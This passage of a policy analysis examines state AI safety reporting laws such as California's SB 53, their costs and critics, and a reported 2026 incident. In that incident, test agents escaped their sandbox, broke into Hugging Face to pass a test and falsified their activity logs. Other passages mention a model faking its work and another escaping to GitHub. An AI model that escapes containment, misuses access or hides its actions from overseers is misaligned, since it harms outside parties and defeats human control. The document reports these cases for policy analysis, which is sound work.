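Frazier's point would be a serious objection to a law about how to train models, but it doesn't apply to reporting duties, because a company can train one model and describe it to three governments. The relevant objection is that states will demand different reports about the same model. So far they mostly haven't, because the three laws share most of their wording.

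The frontier laws have begun to diverge, for instance on incident deadlines and audits, which is better evidence of this patchwork burden than the number of bills. Legislators in 45 states had introduced more than 1,500 AI-related bills by March 2026, according to *The Evidence Gap* (Ramaswamy and Perault, 2026), but that figure covers AI legislation of every kind. In February 2026, the White House told Utah's Senate majority leader that a Utah bill combining published safety plans with protections for children was "unfixable", according to PPC Land's *White House moves to kill Utah's AI safety bill* (2026).

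At the hearing recorded in the House Judiciary Committee's *AI at a Crossroads* (2025), Neil Richards, a law professor at Washington University, defended the states' record. He said states introduced the first broad requirements for website privacy policies and for notifying people of data breaches, and that these rules built the trust that helped technology companies grow.

Several parties to this argument have since shifted their positions. Thierer counted Governor Hochul as an ally because she had said, the week before he testified, that different rules in each state were not "a model for inspiring innovation". Three months later she signed the RAISE Act, which addressed much of her objection by adopting California's wording. After SB 53 was signed, OpenAI said it was pleased that California had created a "critical path toward harmonization with the federal government", and Meta called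 the law a positive step, as Nolan reported. California had given OpenAI much less than it asked for, since Cal OES can accept a federal substitute only for incident reports, and a voluntary agreement with CAISI would not be enough. OpenAI has since proposed a federal law that would also require transparency reports.

### Secrets and security

A trade secret is valuable because competitors don't know it. In *Trade Secrets and the Global AI Arms Race* (2025), John Villasenor, who teaches law and engineering at UCLA, argued that broad transparency rules would force American companies to reveal what sets them apart. He was most concerned about laws that require companies to disclose details of a system's inner workings before anyone has found a flaw in it.

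Villasenor argues that if a government collected descriptions of how each company protects its models, the collection would become a prime target for hackers who work for foreign states. Judging by past breaches, such as the one that exposed the records of 21.5 million people in 2015, they would have a strong chance of getting in. They could then use what they had learned to break into the companies and steal the models or the methods behind them. His example was an executive order from October 2023, since revoked, that would have made developers report the physical and digital protections around their model weights and the location and power of their large computing clusters.

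The trade associations applied the same reasoning to SB 53. They warned that Cal OES would have to protect the quarterly summaries from criminals and foreign adversaries, and that "without ironclad safeguards" the law could make people less safe. They also disliked having to justify redactions, and wanted the law not to require sensitive information at all.

The security risk depends on what the filings contain. The state laws require less than the 2023 order did. Companies don't have to disclose where their computing clusters are, and they choose how much to say about how they protect their weights. The internal-use summaries are the more plausible danger. If a developer wrote that its newest model could reliably get past a particular monitoring system, that would help a thief or saboteur at least as much as it would help an official understand the risk.

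Supporters point to the redactions and the exemption from public records requests. Villasenor accepts transparency rules that companies can obey without endangering their secrets, and he wants governments to promise confidentiality when they require sensitive information. SB 53 partly meets both conditions. He would still strictly limit compelled disclosure, because a promise of confidentiality doesn't protect against hackers. A commentary in Lawfare raised the opposite concern, warning that trade secret law covers so much that even legitimate redactions could leave the public unable to judge a company's safety plan.

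Companies take the commercial risk seriously enough to go to court. xAI has challenged California's separate law on training data, which requires only high-level information (Hattingh, 2026, *xAI’s Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*).

Illinois's audits make the problem worse because an outsider sees the unredacted documents. Meghan Pensyl of the Business Software Alliance, whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, told Illinois senators in April 2026 that audits often require access to confidential business information and that no professional body certifies AI auditors (Pensyl 2026, *Testimony of Meghan Pensyl*). Her remarks on audits concerned software that decides who gets a job or a home, but they apply equally to frontier models.

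### Punish harmful uses instead

Perault and Ramaswamy want states to take action against people who use AI to defraud or discriminate, and not to regulate model development. They complained that neither AB 1018 nor the RAISE Act contained "a single provision that strengthens protections against unsafe or harmful use of AI". They wrote that a malicious developer could sell harmful technology under such a law as long as it built a compliance department first.

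They also expect laws about conduct to go out of date more slowly than laws about technology. Laws against fraud apply whatever tools the fraudster uses, whereas a child-safety law from 1998 still lists fax as a valid way for parents to give consent. Thierer added that states already have the laws they need, and cited the Massachusetts attorney general's office, which said in 2024 that the state's consumer protection, anti-discrimination and data security laws apply to AI.

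Once a developer publishes a model's weights, other people can modify the model and use it anywhere, including in states where the developer has forbidden its use. Pensyl argued that each business should be responsible for what it can control. The trade associations wanted SB 53 to make clear that a developer's duties end when an unaffiliated company substantially modifies its model.

This is a sensible way to divide responsibility for fraud or a biased hiring tool, because the state can find the user and a penalty may deter others. Catastrophic risk is different because someone prepared to release a pathogen is unlikely to be put off by a lawsuit, and a conviction would come only after people had died. There may also be no user in the ordinary sense. For example, no customer had asked OpenAI's agents to break into Hugging Face.

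Frazier's testimony shows the same difficulty. He warned that AI has lowered the barriers to making biological weapons while defenses have not kept up, and he concluded that the federal government should regulate frontier models. Frazier and Thierer would therefore have the federal government regulate how models are developed and the states regulate how they are used. That counts against requiring reports to state governments, but it doesn't rule out requiring them to the federal government.

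Supporters can also say that the reporting laws hardly regulate development, since each company chooses its own safety practices. But the less the laws require, the harder it is to explain how they would prevent harm. This gives some support to Perault and Ramaswamy, who doubted that procedural requirements of this kind lead to safer outcomes.

### Good paperwork and moving thresholds

A company can write an impressive safety framework for a dangerous model, and officials judging compliance may check the document rather than the model because it is much easier. Perault and Ramaswamy quote Jennifer Pahlka, whose book *Recoding America* is about why government technology projects fail, on the "perverse effects of glorifying process". On this view, companies over time hire people who are good at producing documents, and the public mistakes the documents for safety.

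The ban on false statements, which supporters can cite, does not stop a company from writing a truthful framework with low standards. People who want stronger laws also complain about this, but they conclude that the state should check the companies' work, whereas Perault and Ramaswamy conclude that it should stop requiring the paperwork.

Opponents also object to the prospect of further rules. R Street Institute's *California regulation frenzy risks burgeoning AI industry*, a column published after the signing, conceded that most of California's new AI laws were "manageable for the industry". But it argued that such rules "often suffocate ideas a little at a time", and that no industry can thrive when legislators keep threatening to add more.

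Thresholds that spare small firms could stop doing so if computing becomes cheaper and more companies cross a fixed line. Anjney Midha of Andreessen Horowitz predicted this when California was considering SB 1047, in a16z's *SB 1047 what you need to know with Anjney Midha*. His interviewer was wrong to claim that the bill's parameters would have made a Macintosh G4 from the 1990s a national security threat. A G4 performed roughly a billion operations a second and would have needed about three billion years to reach the bill's threshold of 10^26 operations. But Midha's own point is sound, and it is why SB 53's revenue test matters. A startup that can afford a training run of that size in 2030 would still have few obligations under SB 53 until its revenue passed $500 million.

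Legislators could also lower the threshold to cover more developers, but California's legislature narrowed coverage while it was considering SB 53. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, amendments in July 2025 added a revenue threshold of $100 million to avoid overburdening startups. Amendments in September raised it to $500 million. The legislature also removed a provision in earlier drafts that would have let the attorney general redefine who was covered. New York and Illinois then adopted California's thresholds unchanged.

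The list of duties for large developers has grown, and it may soon grow much faster. On December 7, 2026, California legislators introduced several new AI bills. Mowshowitz, a commentator who favors regulation of frontier AI, wrote in *RTFB* (2026) that one of them, AB 1, would bring SB 53 "closer to what it should have been in the first place". Another, SB 27, would limit the computing power that companies spend on AI research and could cap how fast capabilities advance. A third would impose an outright moratorium. PYMNTS's *California Bill Would Put Safety Auditors Inside AI Labs* (2026) reported on a proposal to station independent auditors inside the companies that build the most advanced models.

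Opponents who predicted that a light law would lead to heavier ones can fairly cite these bills, though none has passed. It is less clear that SB 53 caused them. Mowshowitz wrote that he would not have endorsed a bill like SB 27 a year earlier, but changed his mind because AI is advancing so quickly. Legislators might well have proposed SB 27 without any reporting law to build on. Supporters would add that the reports were always meant to inform later rules, so new rules are not a sign that the original law has gone wrong.

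### If the burden proved small

Andreessen Horowitz has become less certain about the costs of state AI laws. In 2025, Perault and Ramaswamy wrote that many of these laws impose costs that "far outweigh" their local benefits. In April 2026, they wrote that courts rarely see systematic data on costs or benefits. They now want disclosure laws to let companies report their compliance costs, and they want officials to review each law every six to twelve months. They still oppose a patchwork of state laws, but they have in effect admitted that their earlier comparison rested on little measurement.

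If such figures showed that a large developer spends a trivial share of its budget on these reports, the complaint about staff and time would mostly disappear, as would the practical side of the patchwork argument. Frazier would still object that Americans in other states live under rules made by legislators they can't vote out, because that objection is about who should govern.

Low compliance costs would not answer Villasenor's objection, because even a single page can contain a valuable secret. They would make the call to regulate uses somewhat less urgent, since a cheap law with the wrong target wastes little money, but the target would still be wrong. Low costs might also strengthen the suspicion that the reports are just paperwork. If a company can comply for almost nothing, that is likely because it was already doing the work or because the law doesn't require anything difficult.

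## The case that the reports ask for too little

A third group agrees with opponents that the reports require little of a large developer, and concludes that states should require more. ARI took this position two months after Newsom signed SB 53. According to ARI's *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a company could comply by writing that it does almost nothing about catastrophic risk because it considers the risk unimportant. It could also drop any commitment by publishing a new policy. ARI expected that, without outside verification, the state would enforce the law only in fairly egregious cases. ARI preferred the original RAISE Act, which required companies to have reasonable safety protocols.

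In 2025 this was a prediction about a law that had not yet taken effect, but since July 2026 the group has been able to cite an actual event.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack. It ran them in an isolated environment with the filters that normally stop them from attacking computer systems turned off. Agents built on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model escaped the environment and broke into Hugging Face, apparently looking for something that would help them pass the test. Nobody had told them to attack a real company. *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026), a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI, calls this the first known autonomous cyber incident involving systems that the public could not yet use.

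Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion on its own, days before OpenAI linked it to the test, according to KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law*. Hugging Face announced the breach on July 16, and OpenAI said on July 21 that its agents were responsible.

Most of what the public knows comes from OpenAI and from METR and Redwood Research, two research groups that it allowed to investigate. The groups found that about 700 agents had joined the attack and that agents had falsified parts of their own activity logs, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. OpenAI limited their investigation to events between June 26 and July 13, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The groups also agreed not to examine how well the company's safeguards had worked or how it had handled the failure, two subjects that a regulator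 would probably have asked about first.

The day before it took responsibility for the break-in, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused another unreleased model, which had escaped its test environment and posted to GitHub, a site for sharing code. Anthropic and Meta then disclosed that their own AI had entered other organizations' systems without permission. Reuters later tied OpenAI's agents to the hijacking of a German website in May, which the company had not disclosed. KQED observed in July that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often such incidents have happened at companies that chose not to disclose them.

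On August 10, Jonathan Snow, who helps run the homeland security division of Cal OES, told a legislative hearing that the Hugging Face break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the Assembly's privacy committee, said at the same hearing that it was unclear whether any company was complying with the law.

### One event, four categories

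California, New York and Illinois define a critical safety incident in the same words, so Snow's answer would probably hold in all three states. Arnold and Llerena went through the definition in July and found that three of its four categories clearly leave the break-in out:

1. Unauthorized access to a model's weights counts only if someone dies or suffers bodily injury. The break-in injured nobody, so it would not have qualified even if the agents had copied a model.
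2. Harm from a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. The agents' conduct was of the right kind. The definition in the California Legislature's *California SB 53* (2025) includes a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight, and also a model's evasion of its developer's control. But the damage was far too small.
3. Loss of control also counts only if it leads to death or bodily injury. In ordinary speech OpenAI had plainly lost control of its agents, but the statute asks for more than that.

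The remaining category covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring. It does not require an injury, but the deception must occur outside a test designed to elicit it and must demonstrate materially increased catastrophic risk.

Arnold and Llerena thought it was unclear whether the agents' behavior met the deception requirement. The agents had bypassed restrictions and tried to pass a test with stolen information, but perhaps they were only using every means available, and nobody outside OpenAI knew whether they had tried to hide what they did. The falsified logs, which came to light a month later, make it much easier to argue that the agents were deceptive.

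The law excludes only evaluations designed to elicit the deceptive behavior, and OpenAI designed this one to measure hacking. The evaluation setting is therefore less of an obstacle than some coverage suggested, such as KQED's report that the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

The remaining requirement is an increase in catastrophic risk, which Arnold and Llerena considered the hardest to satisfy. They point out that most improvements in a model's abilities raise the stakes of what it does, and that an intrusion that caused limited financial loss is far less serious than mass death. But OpenAI's agents simultaneously carried out two of the three kinds of conduct in the statute's definition of catastrophic risk. An official who gave weight to this, and to the falsified logs, could reasonably have decided that OpenAI had to file a report with the state.

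So Cal OES may have read the law too narrowly, and the break-in is weaker evidence of a gap in the law than it first appears. But the uncertainty is also a defect, because the developer first judges whether an event qualifies and has every reason to resolve doubts in its own favor. Arnold and Llerena add that the requirements come in the wrong order, since the duty to report under these laws depends on information that a report is supposed to supply. Often nobody can tell whether a model deceived its developer, or how much danger its behavior signals, until someone has investigated.

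Cal OES would not have learned much from a report anyway, because the form asks for little more than a date and a short statement. OpenAI's voluntary account included more than that, and a spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company had also been in touch with law enforcement and other government authorities. The German website makes it harder to believe that voluntary disclosure works, though opponents of mandatory reporting could cite OpenAI's disclosures as a sign that it does.

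The state might also have learned something from OpenAI's confidential summary of internal-use risks, since the agents were running inside the company. But that depends on whether OpenAI had assessed the risk, and the summary could have arrived months later. Arnold and Llerena warn that a company gains by testing less if it has to report only when it carries out an assessment and the law sets no minimum for that assessment.

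### A theft that has not hurt anyone yet

If an intruder copies the weights of a frontier model, none of the three laws requires the developer to tell the state until someone uses a copy to injure people, which could be months later. The theft becomes a critical safety incident only at that point. Meanwhile, the developer can't undo the theft by recovering the weights, since the thief may have made more copies, and anyone who has one can run the model without the monitoring that the developer applies to its own customers.

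KQED notes that California requires hacked companies to disclose data breaches. A developer might have to notify customers if their personal records were stolen, but it would not have to tell Cal OES if its most capable model were stolen. Arnold and Llerena think a reporting law should at least cover theft and loss of control, even when no one has been injured.

Although hypothetical, the theft makes a clearer case for amending the law than the Hugging Face break-in does, because the statute plainly doesn't cover the theft, however "deceptive" is interpreted. An early report would be useful because officials could warn other developers in time to look for the same intruder.

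### "Designed to be updated"

Cal OES told Mission Local that SB 53 is not meant to make AI companies report every cybersecurity incident. That is sensible as a general rule, because large companies face attempted intrusions all the time and an office would learn little from a report of each one. But this incident differed from the usual intrusion by an outsider because a company's own models attacked someone else, and legislators could easily write a rule for such cases without requiring a report of every phishing email.

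Newsom's spokesperson, Tara Gallegos, gave a different answer, saying that SB 53 "was designed to be updated based on evolving threats and needs". But the law provides few ways to update it. The Department of Technology's recommendations concern the definition of a frontier model, according to MultiState's *California’s Newsom to Decide on AI Safety Bill, Again*, so they could change which models the law covers but not the list of incidents. In practice, updating SB 53 means passing another bill, as with any other law. Newsom's administration did propose wider incident reporting three months after the August hearing.

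Senator Wiener blamed the veto of SB 1047. In July he had told KQED that he still thought SB 53 was strong. In September he told Mission Local that he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in, "given the multiple state pathways to trigger the bill".

Wiener is right that SB 1047 was broader, since it required neither injury nor deception. But an incident had to demonstrably raise the risk of a critical harm, which is close to the SB 53 requirement that the break-in is least likely to meet. An official who thought the event too small to show increased catastrophic risk under one law might have said the same under the other. A report would also have reached the state only after the attack. Wiener was running for Congress and had an interest in showing that he had been right in 2024.

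SB 1047's other provisions give its defenders a better argument. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode AI, said the bill would have let California start work on mandatory audits and obligations to prevent loss of control. Those measures could have mattered before July, though it's unclear whether an auditor would have spotted the weakness in OpenAI's test environment.

### What fuller reports would contain

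Arnold and Llerena want the duty to report to depend on whether an event would change what the government or the public believes about the risks. Good candidates for reporting are unexpected behavior, signs of advanced ability in biology or hacking, and failures of safety or security measures. Deception or loss of control would be enough to trigger a report, but neither would be necessary. The narrow categories in today's laws would apply only to disclosures that take a company a lot of work.

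One difficulty is the potential number of incidents. A few months before the break-in, METR found that models "routinely attempted to cheat" on its hardest tasks. In one case, a model that was supposed to update a web app instead produced a screenshot of a fake version. A developer running thousands of agents could see such behavior every day. "Unexpected" is also at least as hard to define as "deceptive", and cheating becomes less unexpected as it becomes more common.

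Arnold and Llerena would handle this by giving an agency limited power to revise the categories by rule. Officials could add new kinds of events and drop those they had come to understand. This seems right, because a legislature that meets for part of the year can't keep a list of AI failures up to date. But the agency must be able to sort the reports it receives. Ziosi and colleagues say how to triage incident information is one of the early design choices that will shape how California manages AI risk for years.

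A second change would shift the reports' focus from released models to unreleased ones. Developers are likely to be the first and most sophisticated users of their own models, and they may run them with fewer safeguards, as OpenAI did in July. The gap between a company's internal models and its public ones may also grow as AI speeds up its research. Arnold and Llerena therefore favor regular reports on models in internal use, with minimum requirements so that a company can't shorten the report by skipping tests. They cite METR's argument that a regular schedule also avoids the rush to finish assessments just before a launch.

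The reports would also have to say more. Among the questions that remained open after OpenAI's first account of the break-in were these:

- How hard was it for the agents to get out, and had OpenAI secured the environment properly?
- Did the instructions or incentives in the test push them toward breaking rules?
- How long did OpenAI take to notice, and had it seen similar behavior before?
- How soon did it warn Hugging Face?
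- When would it start testing these models again, and with what protection?

No one could write a form that covers every question of this sort, so Arnold and Llerena would let the agency investigate after a serious event. They would limit the burden of reporting by letting the company send a brief notice at first and a full report once it has dealt with the problem.

All of this is still reporting, so a company that answered every question could carry on as before, however embarrassing its answers. An independent audit like the one Illinois will require wouldn't force a change either if the auditor only produces a document. ARI's complaint about standards goes beyond reporting. If a statute says that a company's protections must be adequate, an official can tell the company that they aren't, and the company then has to change what it does. The first version of the RAISE Act set such a standard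 by barring the release of models that posed an unreasonable risk.

### OpenAI asks for a stronger law

In August 2026 OpenAI became the first major AI company to ask California to strengthen SB 53, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*. A year earlier, OpenAI had wanted the state to defer to federal and international arrangements.

OpenAI now wanted SB 53 to cover models still in training or evaluation. Developers would have to monitor these models for behavior that could get past another organization's security and compromise its confidential information. OpenAI also wanted stronger cybersecurity protections throughout a model's development.

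In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, wrote that a company should have to promptly notify "affected parties" in writing when a model under development breaks through their security and materially accesses, alters or destroys protected systems or confidential information. He supported federal reporting requirements for other serious incidents. The notice he describes would have gone to Hugging Face, but not necessarily to Cal OES.

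His trigger is much clearer than the one in SB 53, and also much narrower than what Arnold and Llerena want:

| Event | SB 53 | Lehane's proposed notice | Arnold and Llerena's proposed report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | No, according to Cal OES | Yes, to Hugging Face | Yes |
| Unreleased model escapes and posts to GitHub, but breaks into nothing | Probably not | No | Yes |
| Thief copies model weights and nobody suffers injury | No | No | Yes |
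| Model fakes its work in a test, with no effect outside the company | Probably not | No | Perhaps, if it revealed something new |

Critics had mixed feelings about the request. Calvin welcomed it because the idea that a model can be dangerous before release is still new to policymakers, and it helps if they hear it from OpenAI. But he found OpenAI's claim to have supported SB 53 "a little funny", given how the company had behaved at the time. Miles Brundage, who used to run policy research at OpenAI, wrote that companies can't complain about an irresponsible race "while fighting commonsense guardrails". Pranav Dixit of Business Insider offered a more cynical reading, that the request lets OpenAI advertise how good its unreleased models are at hacking and then take credit for slowing them down.

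OpenAI says it reconsidered some bills after the recent jump in capabilities. That may well be true, but the company may also have been responding to an embarrassing incident, over which California sued it in November. Either way, its proposal goes further than a reporting duty. A leading developer was asking a state to regulate how companies develop AI, through rules on how they must monitor a model in training or secure its test environment.

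The request came in the last days of the legislative session, and SB 53's definition of an incident was still the same when the next session opened in December.

### Auditors whom nobody has to hire

California's legislature passed two bills about third-party AI auditors, and Newsom signed both on September 9, according to StateScoop's *Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (2026). OpenAI endorsed them the same day, too late to influence the legislature's vote.

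Under SB 813, the state will certify independent verification organizations. The State of California's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) describes these organizations as having enough technical expertise to review AI models for safety risks and recommend ways to address them. AB 1405 sets standards for the independence, transparency and integrity of the auditors who register with the state. The sponsors amended the two bills to work together, according to State Sen. Jerry McNerney's *Sen. McNerney and Asm. Bauer-Kahan Partner on AI Safety Standards and Verification*.

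Both laws regulate the people who might one day check developers' reports, but neither requires developers to file a new one. The laws could still bring information to the state indirectly. *AB 1405 (Bauer-Kahan)*, a Senate Judiciary Committee analysis of an earlier version of the bill, lists an official inquiry from a state or federal regulator among the cases in which an auditor could disclose a client's information. But an official could question an auditor only if a developer had chosen to hire one.

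The two laws would matter much more if California made audits compulsory, because the state would then have qualified people to carry them out. Later in September, Newsom ordered state agencies to speed up work on both laws. *Newsom orders new AI safety rules for state agencies* (Kuang, 2026) reported that the same order revived parts of the bill he vetoed in 2024, including the idea of a "kill switch".

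### From reports to orders

The recommendations that the Governor of California released on November 18 include wider incident reporting, which would only give other people more information about a company. The rest would control what the company may build or run. The state would set baseline safety standards, require independent testing from training through deployment, and let officials order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. It could also cap recursive self-improvement, in which an AI model designs its own successor without human input. Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026).

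Two bills introduced on December 7 would put much of this into law. Attorney General Rob Bonta, Encode AI and the Secure AI Project sponsor both. The bills are at a very early stage, and the session's main work doesn't begin until January 4, 2027.

AB 1, by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, would rewrite SB 53. According to her *ASSURE Act AI Safety Standards, Uniform Review, and Enforcement Act* (2026), the bill's definition of a critical safety incident would cover the past summer's loss-of-control incidents. Developers would have 24 hours to report instead of 15 days, and one hour if lives were at imminent risk. The bill would also strengthen whistleblower protections.

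It would also cover more companies. Mowshowitz reports that the computing threshold would fall from 10^26 operations to 10^25. A developer would count as large if it spent more than $100 million a year on frontier research and development, whatever its revenue. That would include well-funded startups with no sales yet, which SB 53 mostly exempts.

Up to this point AB 1 is a stricter reporting law. Its other provisions move by degrees toward control:

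- Cal OES could order a company to disclose information about an incident. This is the investigative power that Arnold and Llerena asked for, and the company would still only be handing over facts.
- Developers would have to assess a frontier model for catastrophic risk before using it internally. SB 53 asks for a summary of whatever assessments a company has made, whereas AB 1 would make it carry one out. The company would have to wait for the result, so the duty would slow development a little even if the result were reassuring. According to Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026), it would also have to address severe threats before going ahead, and at that point the state is regulating conduct.
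- The state would assign evaluators to work inside large developers. This is inspection, and it answers a standard complaint about audits, since the company would no longer choose who checks it. Whether it amounts to control depends on what follows when an evaluator objects.
- Cal OES could order a company to suspend a model's training, use or release. This is control in the plainest sense. A developer might have filed every report on time and in full and still have to stop.

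**SB 27**, by Senator Josh Becker, also begins with a report. Each month, developers would publish how they divide their computing power among reducing risks, research and development, and serving customers, and an independent party would verify the figures. Current laws don't require anything similar. Outsiders would get an early sign that a company was using most of its computing power to build its next model. Competitors would also learn a good deal about the company's plans, so Villasenor's worry about trade secrets applies more strongly to SB 27 than to SB 53.

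Besides imposing demanding disclosure rules, the bill would let Cal OES limit the computing power that goes into frontier research and development, and delay or restrict a company's use of new models to automate AI research. Companies would also have to devote a minimum share of resources to reducing risks. The monthly report exists largely to make these limits enforceable, because an official can't cap a share without knowing what it is. CBS News' *California AG, state senator, introduce bill to strengthen AI guardrails* (2026) uses the phrase "speed limits", and Mowshowitz, who endorses the bill, writes that its purpose is to slow progress.

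Some supporters of AB 1 are less sure about SB 27. Mowshowitz cites several employees of AI companies who welcomed both bills. But he also cites the commentator known as Roon, who thinks AB 1 seems good but has mixed feelings about SB 27 because it might cap the share of computing that goes to research. Someone could also think developers should report every escaped agent and stolen model to the states, but doubt that an emergency services office should decide how fast AI advances.

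Adding control can also discourage companies from reporting. Under SB 53, Cal OES gains no power to stop a company's work when the company reports an incident. Under AB 1, the same report could lead to an order halting an expensive training run, so a company unsure whether an event qualifies would have a stronger reason to decide that it doesn't. The evaluators would help because they would be on site, and the state would not have to wait for the company to come forward.

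## What reporting costs and who bears it

Opponents say that reporting takes staff and money away from better uses, but the published figures on its cost are few and weak. They come from a federal agency's estimate, a researcher who asked chatbots, and California's budget requests, and none comes from a developer's accounts. These rough figures suggest that the paperwork is a small expense for the companies that have the full set of duties. The testing and security that the paperwork describes cost far more.

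### The Commerce Department's 5,000 hours

In September 2024 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) proposed a federal reporting requirement similar to the later state ones. Companies would have had to notify BIS every quarter if they were training a model with more than 10^26 operations or planned to within six months. Owners of very large computing clusters would also have had to report. The notice itself would have been only an email (Federal Register, 2024). BIS would then have sent questions about training plans, the protection of model weights and safety test results, and the company would have had 30 days to answer.

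BIS estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year for all new respondents together, and it thought that "between zero and 15 companies" exceeded the thresholds. It did not explain how it calculated the hours or put a dollar value on them. Rinehart (2025), in *How much might AI legislation cost in the US?*, divided the hours among 15 companies and got 333 each, the lowest figure the estimate allows. If only five companies had qualified, each would have faced 1,000 hours.

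Rinehart reports that TechNet and the US Chamber of Commerce called the estimate of 5,000 hours a significant underestimate. CCIA (2024), one of the trade associations that later opposed SB 53, called quarterly reports too heavy a burden and asked for one or two a year, with 60 days to answer follow-up questions. The only dollar figure Rinehart found came from Peko Wan, the chief executive of Pundi X, who said that companies might pay between $570,000 and $815,500 a year. Pundi X helps shops accept cryptocurrency, so it would not have expected to file reports itself.

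Nobody was able to check any of these numbers against experience. BIS was acting under President Biden's October 2023 executive order on AI, which *What's Next for the AI Diffusion Rule*, by the law firm Jenner & Block, describes as "now-repealed". Rinehart was still calling the BIS rule a proposal in March 2025. The Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) traces the high computing thresholds in the state bills back to Biden's order.

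The comparison with the state laws is loose. BIS wanted more sensitive detail than the states do, and it could have kept asking questions. But unlike the states, it would not have required companies to publish anything.

### Asking chatbots

Rinehart, who writes for the American Enterprise Institute, suspected that official estimates are generally too low. He told three chatbots to act as compliance officers at a company subject to the BIS rule. For the first year, ChatGPT estimated 280 hours, Grok 380 and Claude 1,140. Rinehart concluded that officials tend to underestimate the burden of AI rules. The results for this rule give little support to that conclusion, since ChatGPT's estimate is below the official 333 hours and Grok's is close to it.

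Three months later, Rinehart (2025) tried the same method on New York's bill in *Why New York's New AI Legislation Is Problematic*. The chatbots estimated that compliance would take 1,070 to 2,810 hours in the first year and 280 to 1,600 hours in each later year. A full-time employee works about 2,000 hours a year, so the first year would require roughly half to one and a half full-time employees.

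This estimate is probably too high for the current RAISE Act. The chatbots were given a version that included outside audits, required testing procedures and a ban on releasing unreasonably risky models, all of which New York has since dropped. They were also asked for the hours needed to comply, rather than the extra hours for a company that already writes safety policies and system cards. But the estimate covers only one state, and it counts staff hours without the fees for outside auditors, which Illinois will require companies to pay from 2028.

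Rinehart calls his estimates "heroic" and a "gut check", but official estimates aren't much more reliable. He cites the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies and in 2018 reviewed 200 official estimates of paperwork. It found one that was too low by as much as $270 million and another that was too high by more than 12 million hours.

### Writing about security and paying for it

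In August 2026 OpenAI said that stronger security for training and evaluating its models had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research", according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026), in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*. OpenAI was describing the engineering work and computing power it used to control its models after the break-in at Hugging Face, though opponents of the state laws could easily quote this as the cost of regulation. SB 53 only makes a company describe its protections, which costs very little compared with the protections themselves.

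Only one of the estimates separates time spent writing from time spent on other work, and it comes from a poor source. *New York RAISE Act Compliance Analysis* is an unverified chatbot answer that a user published online, and it covers the heavier version of the bill. It estimates that first-year compliance takes 2,100 to 2,800 hours, including 400 to 600 for the safety protocol. If that is even roughly right, the protocol, which is the main document, takes about a fifth of the time.

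Some costs are partly for writing reports and partly for security. To report an incident within 72 hours, a company has to notice it quickly enough. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* advises developers to monitor for theft of weights and loss of control, and to make sure staff can tell a technical bug from a critical safety incident in time to file. A careful developer would want most of this anyway, but the law adds the cost of having someone on call who knows the statutory definitions.

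A published framework also makes it harder for a company to cut spending on safety, because it has to justify publicly why it is dropping a test it had promised. This is a cost of the law, though supporters would say the law is meant to have this effect.

Estimates of the hours spent on reporting also leave out the cost of delay. Suppose a model would bring in $1 billion a year, but an unfinished transparency report holds it back for a week. The company would postpone or lose about $19 million in sales, far more than any estimate of the cost of writing the report. A company can avoid this by drafting the report while tests are still running, but Google was late with its model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the risk of delay is plausible.

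### What the states spend, and who pays them

In California, taxpayers pay for the state's side of the work. According to a September 2025 Senate floor analysis of SB 53, the state's Department of Justice expected to spend $1.1 million in the first year and $2 million a year after that, mostly on eight staff. These figures did not include costs for Cal OES, which late amendments assigned to receive the reports.

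The governor's budget for 2026–27 filled the gap. According to the California Senate Budget and Fiscal Review Committee's *Subcommittee No. 5 Agenda* (2026), it proposed:

- $2.2 million for the Department of Justice, falling to $2.1 million a year, for eight posts;
- $618,000 a year for Cal OES, for two posts.

The total is $2.8 million in the first year, about seven cents per Californian. In March 2026 the committee's staff recommended leaving both items open, so the final amounts may differ. By comparison, the same budget proposed three positions and $668,000 for Cal OES to help cities and counties plan for pets in evacuations.

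Neither figure includes the cost of planning CalCompute, a proposed public computing cluster that SB 53 also told the state to plan. The state expected that work to cost $2.5 million, which is separate from the cost of reporting. The floor analysis gave no figure for enforcing the whistleblower protections.

New York and Illinois will charge large developers for the states' own costs. The RAISE Act's text from the New York State Senate calls for "pro rata shares" but doesn't specify the amount, or whether a company's share depends on its revenue, its number of models or how many companies register. If the work cost New York $2.7 million a year, about what California expects to spend, and ten companies split it equally, each would pay $270,000. The total and the number of companies are both assumptions, but they suggest the fee could cost a company about as much as the paperwork.

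### How many companies

BIS's estimate of up to 15 companies is now two years old, and it included owners of large computing clusters. At the time, BIS believed the threshold of 10^26 operations was above "all or virtually all models in use".

That has changed. In 2026 OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI very probably pass both the computing and revenue thresholds, and several other large technology companies may too. A total of between five and 15 seems a reasonable guess, and it is hard to be more precise while developers don't have to disclose how much computing power they used. New York's public list of registered developers should provide an official count in 2027.

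Forecasts count models, not companies. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025) estimates how much computing power the world will have for AI, then divides it among models of different sizes in line with trends from 2017 to 2023. It projects 45 to 148 models above 10^26 operations by the end of 2028, with 90% confidence. Above 10^25, the threshold that California's AB 1 would adopt, it projects 103 to 306, so the bill would roughly double the number of models covered. According to the paper, its central projections are probably too low because of how models were chosen for its database.

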